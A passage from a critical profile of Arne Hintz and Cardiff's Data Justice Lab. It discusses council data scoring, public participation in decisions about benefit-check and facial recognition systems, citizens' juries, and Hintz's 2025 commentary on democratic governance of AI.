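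In their 2019 article, Dencik and colleagues raise a deeper objection to scoring, that staff who rely on a database may come to see poverty as a trait of certain families. The database records a child's absences from school and a parent's benefit claims, but not cuts to the school's budget or the insecurity of the work on offer. The danger is plausible, but it comes from how a council uses the data as well as from the data themselves. Bristol also added up its individual scores to find which schools had the greatest need, and a council could use such information to argue for more money.

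### Critics of scoring and a critic of the study

Managers and developers mostly raised concerns about errors in the data and colleagues who distrusted technology. The ten people the team interviewed from civil society, most of them from organisations such as Liberty and Disabled People Against Cuts, talked about discrimination and stigma. A welfare rights activist said that the benefits ministry kept a "troubled family" marker on people's records after their problems were over. Netpol, a group that monitors the police, pointed out that scoring harms only a minority, who have little political power to change it.

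In November 2018 the lab brought frontline staff and campaigners together to give evidence for the UN's special rapporteur on extreme poverty, who was investigating austerity in Britain. Participants said that data systems often treat poverty itself as a risk.

Maranke Wieringa, a researcher at Utrecht University, reviewed the study for the journal *Information Polity*. In Wieringa (2019), *Data scores as governance*, she praises the case studies and the lab's online search tool, which by then held more than 5,300 documents on public data systems. She complains that the team blurred the difference between councils that had no system and councils that gave no information. Her complaint is only partly fair. The team counted these replies separately, but conceded that some councils might have had a system and not recognised the term "data analytics". In a table of the more useful replies, it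 also grouped refusals with questions that councils had ignored.

Her other, more serious criticism is that the team paid little attention to the people who used the scores at work, so it could not establish how much the scores changed their decisions. The interviews also left out residents who had been through the process and relied on campaigners to speak for them, who are more likely to hear from people who have had a bad experience.

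### Benefit checks and facial recognition

The 2018 study ended with a call for more public involvement, and the lab studied what that could look like in its next project. *Civic Participation in the Datafied Society* (2022), by Hintz, Dencik, Redden, Treré, Jess Brand and Warne, presents research from 2019 to 2021, so its findings describe Britain up to 2021. Each part was led by one team member within a common design, and the team presents the results as collective work.

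The project had six themes: institutions, models of civic engagement, oversight bodies, civil society strategies, alternative ways of organising data, and data literacy. For the first theme, the team examined two technologies and asked whether the public had any say in their use.

One was risk-based verification, which councils use to decide how much proof a claimant has to provide for housing and council tax benefit. In 2011 the Department for Work and Pensions recommended the method to councils but let them decide whether to use it. Hintz and colleagues found that councils had hardly ever consulted the public about it, and that nearly all of them thought there was no need to. Yet claimants with a high risk rating have to produce more documents than those with a low one, and the formula behind the rating belongs to a private company. The researchers also point to doubts about the formula's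 accuracy and call the lack of consultation "disappointing and inadequate".

The other technology was facial recognition. South Wales Police and London's Metropolitan Police had made some effort to inform the public, but had not let people's views meaningfully shape policy. The team believes the forces missed an opportunity to seek those views through their ethics committees and advisory groups. In Scotland, by contrast, campaigners had been able to debate the technology, the approach to it was more cautious, and the remit of a new Biometrics Commissioner appeared to include public engagement. Since the technology was the same, the comparison suggests that the lack of public involvement in England and Wales was a political choice.

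### Mini-publics

A mini-public, such as a citizens' jury or citizens' assembly, is a small cross-section of the population that meets to deliberate on a public issue. The organisers usually select the members at random, and the members then work out principles or policy proposals. In 2019, a citizens' jury in Manchester considered the use of AI for decisions in criminal justice, recruitment and healthcare. In 2020, a summit in London brought together 100 people to discuss health and care data, and a Citizens' Biometrics Council discussed police use of facial recognition.

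Hintz and colleagues conclude that people without expert knowledge can deal with highly technical subjects, because ordinary citizens at these events investigated the subject and produced detailed proposals. This shows that the public can contribute, but not that the proposals were good, though expert committees do not always produce good proposals either. Many of the decisions also depend on values as much as on engineering. For example, people deciding how many mistakes to accept from a facial recognition system need to know how often it makes them, but they do not need to be able to build one.

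The team is more sceptical about what mini-publics can change. These panels often had the most direct effect when their task was narrow, but a narrow task gives the institution that pays for the event a lot of control. It can choose the question, leave out the option of not using a technology, and influence how participants see the issue. Afterwards it can present its policy as the will of the people. Hintz and his co-authors call this danger "participation-washing". The participants cannot make the decision themselves, much like the civil society groups Hintz had watched at the UN summit in Geneva.

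Random selection is also a problem if scoring mainly affects poor families and minorities, because a representative sample will include only a few of the people with the most at stake. The team wants organisers to balance having a cross-section of society against including marginalised groups, which weakens the claim that participants speak for everyone.

In 2021 the government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation inspected Bristol's data team and urged the council to start deliberating with local communities. Its reviewers wrote that "Legality is not the same as legitimacy", as Wilding and Burgess found in government records.

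### Other ways to take part

Many bodies oversaw the use of data in Britain, and their tasks overlapped. Some had no enforcement powers and had to rely on guidance and ethical frameworks. They took up individual complaints but consulted the public only in short projects.

Campaign groups went to court, lobbied, and helped people use their data protection rights. Most of this happened after the harm was done. Some of the groups told the team that digital rights and social justice organisations still worked largely apart. Dencik, Hintz and Cable had complained of the same divide in 2016.

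One alternative the team discusses is to give residents a say when a council buys a data system, so that they can object before the council has signed a contract and trained its staff. Other proposals include treating data as a public good, rewriting algorithms to correct for past discrimination, setting up permanent citizens' bodies with access to decision-makers, and letting Black and other marginalised communities build their own data systems. Hintz and colleagues warn that new technology will achieve little without wider social change.

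They are also cautious about data literacy, meaning people's understanding of how institutions collect and use data. Online tools mostly reach people who are already interested, and knowing more does not necessarily lead people to act. The focus groups after the Snowden leaks had suggested the same. Literacy tools worked better when a particular community made or used them for its own purposes.

In 2022 the four directors published a book, *Data Justice*, on the field that gave the lab its name. The participation project also produced a guidebook to data literacy tools and, in 2021, a guidebook for the public sector on how to involve citizens when introducing data systems. The public sector guidebook is meant for institutions like the councils that had seen no need to consult anyone about benefit checks, but they do not have to follow it.

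## Current posts and writing on AI governance

In June 2026 Hintz was Reader (a British rank just below professor) and Director of Postgraduate Research at Cardiff's School of Journalism, Media and Culture, and co-director of the Data Justice Lab, according to Cardiff University's *Leading critical data and AI scholars gather in Cardiff* (2026). An older Cardiff University profile also lists him as director of the MA in Digital Media and Society. Rebecca Saunders has since taken over that degree, according to Cardiff University's *Academic staff*.

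### A lab in three countries

Three of the lab's four directors have left Cardiff, starting with Redden. In 2020, FIMS News announced in *FIMS pleased to welcome two new faculty members* that she would join Western University in Ontario within months, so she probably did part of the lab's work on public participation from Canada. She still works at Western, according to the university's *Joanna Redden*.

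Dencik was still a contact for the lab in July 2023, according to Cardiff University's *Rewatching the Data Justice Conference* (2023). By early 2025 she had moved to Goldsmiths, University of London. She is a professor there and leads its research on AI justice, according to Goldsmiths' *Lina Dencik*. She has also won a €2.5 million European grant to study how public bodies in Europe's welfare states use AI, as Goldsmiths' *€2.5 million project examines use of AI and platform providers* reports.

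Treré was at Cardiff in June 2023, according to the programme of that month's Data Justice Lab conference, *Collective Experiences in the Datafied Society* (2023). He has since moved to the University of Santiago de Compostela in Spain, where he leads a project on the environmental impact of digital infrastructure, according to CiTIUS, a research centre at the university. His Bluesky profile names Valencia and Cardiff, so he may have held a post in Valencia in between.

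The lab is still formally based at Cardiff. Mapping the Arts and Humanities' *Data Justice Lab*, a June 2026 entry in a British register of research bodies, places it in the journalism school and lists Goldsmiths, Western Ontario and Santiago among its partners. Hintz is the only academic listed on Cardiff University's page *The Data Justice Lab*, and the only one of the three founders who still works at Cardiff, where the lab began.

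The lab has organised four international conferences. In 2018 speakers approached data justice from a range of perspectives, and in 2021 they discussed obstacles to public participation. The 2023 conference was about groups and communities, because the organisers thought discussions of datafication too often focused only on individuals. Hintz chaired a session on public engagement, in which Emily Rempel of the University of Liverpool asked how people's ideas of "the public" affect who gets included. Cardiff counted more than 200 participants that year, while Dencik, Hintz and colleagues put the number close to 300 in their *Introduction* (2025).

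Linnet Taylor of Tilburg University in the Netherlands also spoke in 2023. In 2025, Hintz published a reply to her work on AI. Azadeh Akbari of the University of Twente, who thinks data justice relies too much on participation, spoke as well.

### The 2025 commentary

*Governing artificial intelligence means governing data* (Taylor, de Souza and colleagues, 2025) examines what just rules for AI would look like if they began with the data behind it, and compares several practical ways of managing data. In a data trust, trustees look after data on other people's behalf. In a data cooperative, members pool their data and decide together who may use it. Under indigenous data sovereignty, indigenous peoples control data about themselves.

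*Governing artificial intelligence means governing data* proposes four benchmarks for these models. A good model strengthens public infrastructure and public goods, includes the people concerned, lets them contest decisions and hold someone to account, and requires responsibility for effects in other parts of the world. Taylor and colleagues use the benchmarks to judge whether a model would really redistribute power.

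In his reply, *Governing AI and the democratisation of governance* (2025), Hintz accepts their starting point that AI depends on data analytics. He welcomes the reminder when so much of the discussion is about what AI can supposedly do. He calls their article "an essential building-block" for bringing data justice into AI policy, and contrasts this task with the British government's plan of January 2025 to "turbocharge AI" and remove obstacles to the industry's growth.

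Starting from data suits the council systems the lab had studied better than it suits general-purpose AI models. If a model can write software or persuade voters, control over its training data settles only some of the questions about what its developers and users should be free to do with it.

Hintz's main objection is that data trusts and cooperatives do little to change the politics behind AI. His example is that governments choose to use AI to detect benefit fraud rather than tax evasion. A cooperative of benefit claimants could perhaps refuse to hand over its members' data, but it could not make the government pursue tax evaders instead. Hintz grants that such bodies can expose a one-sided use of AI and limit the damage, but he wants people to combine them with efforts to change the political and economic conditions that led to that use. He quotes Taylor and colleagues' remark that contestability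 "is a question of power, not design", so they would probably not disagree with him.

He also sees three dangers to democracy. First, mass data collection shifts power from citizens to the state, as he had argued with Dencik and Wahl-Jorgensen in their 2018 book. Second, residents of "smart" cities often choose only between technical options set by others, and have no say in what kind of city it should be. Third, automating the main processes that organise a society has "anti-democratic and totalitarian implications". Hintz takes the third claim from Shoshana Zuboff's *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* and adds no argument of his own. The first has better support, including from the lab's study of Bristol.

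Hintz therefore asks for "more profound mechanisms of civic control, influence and accountability at every level", from the decision to use a particular AI system to the norms behind AI policy. He wants new institutions such as cooperatives, but he also wants to expand forms of intervention that he calls rather "traditional". These include community groups and social movements that oppose AI in policing and welfare, established civil society organisations that campaign and lobby, and mini-publics such as citizens' juries. He also mentions individuals who deliberately disconnect from digital services.

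He concedes that, as the lab found in 2022, organisers can steer mini-publics and citizens seldom get to decide anything. Participants often described the experience as positive and empowering, but people can feel empowered without having any influence.

He defends participation by arguing that its different forms add up. A jury or a local protest may change little by itself, but together they affect what people consider an acceptable use of AI, which in turn affects policy. For example, he credits Data for Black Lives, an American movement, with influencing how people understand datafication. He also cites research by Redden and others on AI systems that governments cancelled, and writes that civil society affected whether some systems continued.

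Cancelled systems are better evidence than changes in norms, because outsiders can check whether a government still uses a system but cannot easily trace a change in norms to anyone in particular. However, authorities also drop systems for other reasons, as Bristol did.

Hintz wants the views of marginalised groups to carry particular weight, but he does not explain in the commentary whose view should prevail if a randomly selected jury approves a system that those groups reject.

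### Participation under authoritarian rule

In *The politics of data justice*, Akbari (2024) objects to this kind of remedy. She argues that many data justice projects offer participation as the solution to injustice but seldom discuss what participation could mean in an authoritarian state. In her view, they also treat people as if everyone were equally able to make decisions and unaffected by datafication.

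Akbari uses the economist Albert Hirschman's distinction between exit, when people unhappy with an organisation leave it, and voice, when they stay and try to change it. She thinks many participatory approaches offer only these two options. Drawing on postcolonial theory, she argues that datafication dehumanises individuals and groups, and that the usual language of privacy, data protection and digital harm cannot deal with this. She would turn digital literacy into the kind of education the Brazilian educator Paulo Freire proposed, which was meant to help oppressed people reclaim their humanity.

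Hintz's commentary appeared after Akbari's article but does not respond to it. It still partly answers the charge of treating everyone alike, since he stresses that datafication affects poor, racialised and otherwise marginalised people in particular ways. He also wants them to help identify "possible limits to datafication", which goes further than asking them how a council should use a system it has already bought.

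His proposals still fit Hirschman's scheme fairly well. Disconnecting is exit, and juries, campaigns and protests are forms of voice. Voice can include the demand to abolish a system, so this is not necessarily a fault. Akbari's point about what datafication does to people is harder to answer. If officials already see someone as a fraud risk, they may not take that person seriously as a participant. Hintz's remedies require people to use the agency that he worries datafication weakens.

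Hintz has no answer for how citizens could take part in AI governance in authoritarian states. A citizens' jury is of little use unless its members can criticise the government safely and the government has some reason to listen. An authoritarian government could also control such events completely, and it may outlaw protest movements and independent campaign groups.

He knew the problem from experience, since Tunisian delegates had disrupted civil society meetings before the UN summit in Tunis. But his 2018 article with Milan on authoritarianism, listed among his publications at Cardiff University, is about "the liberal West", and his evidence on mini-publics comes from Britain. The commentary makes a reasonable case for democracies, where governments at least claim to answer to the public, but it does not show how people elsewhere could gain any control over AI.

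### Collective responses

Akbari's article appeared in a special issue of *Information, Communication & Society* that the lab's four directors edited and introduced. The directors wanted to know how people could respond to datafication collectively. Dencik and colleagues contrast this collective approach with an "individualist paradigm". Privacy law, for example, typically relies on each person's consent to the use of their data, even though a council can also draw conclusions about a family from data on similar families.

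In *‘Rescuing’ data justice?*, Dencik (2025) makes the fullest case for the collective approach. She argues that the dominant responses to datafication turn injustice into a matter for individuals and markets. Her alternative draws on the socialist use of justice to criticise existing society and the feminist use of it to empower people within that society. Both traditions begin with the social relations in which people experience injustice, so Dencik wants data justice to challenge the wider distribution of power as well as the technology.

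Collective action could help with the weakness Hintz concedes. A citizens' jury usually disbands after giving advice, which the organisers can ignore, whereas a trade union continues to exist and can bargain with an employer or call a strike. Dencik had already written about unions and AI in 2021. Hintz's own list includes community groups and civil society organisations, so he and Dencik differ mainly in emphasis. But an authoritarian state can ban a union as easily as it can control a jury, so collective action does not resolve Akbari's objection either.

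### Advice to officials and the 2026 conference

The Data Justice Lab continues to advise the officials who would have to share power with the public. Around the winter of 2025–26, it announced a new guidebook on its home page, *Exploring social justice in the age of datafication*. The guidebook, *Involving the public in AI governance*, gives public sector leaders an overview of the subject. According to the announcement, public bodies are introducing AI faster and faster while residents have little say in it. The lab made a similar complaint in its 2021 guidebook, *Advancing civic participation in algorithmic decision-making*, by Warne, Dencik and Hintz.

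Public sector leaders are a sensible audience because they decide whether to consult anyone before buying a system. But they also organise some mini-publics, and Hintz sees organisers' control over mini-publics as a problem.

The fourth conference, The Datafied State, brought around 200 scholars to Cardiff on 1 and 2 June 2026. *CfP* (2025), the call for papers Hintz had circulated the previous October, explained the theme by saying that researchers had paid a lot of attention to the harm data systems do to communities, but perhaps less to how these systems had changed the state. It added that the state had helped to spread these systems, and mentioned the surveillance that Snowden revealed, the management of the Covid-19 pandemic and the everyday delivery of public services.

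In a keynote speech, Sarah Myers West of the American research centre AI Now argued that it matters less whether ChatGPT is "good" than whether the unaccountable power of AI companies is good for society. Hintz was more cautious after the conference, telling Cardiff University that public services, government interventions and crisis management now rely heavily on AI, which "can be an effective tool". He wanted closer scrutiny of the role of technology and its providers. He considered research on the relationship between governments and technology companies pivotal for "advancing democracy", since people see the two as "closer than ever".

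Much of this repeats the call for papers almost word for word, so it represents the conference's agenda more than a new conclusion. But it addresses a gap in the 2025 commentary, where nearly all the examples of public control concern governments' use of AI. A citizens' jury can advise a police force against using facial recognition, but it has no authority over the company that develops the software. In his remarks, Hintz did not propose a way to control such companies.

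Neither the commentary nor the June 2026 remarks mention catastrophic risks from AI, the AI safety summits, or alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend).
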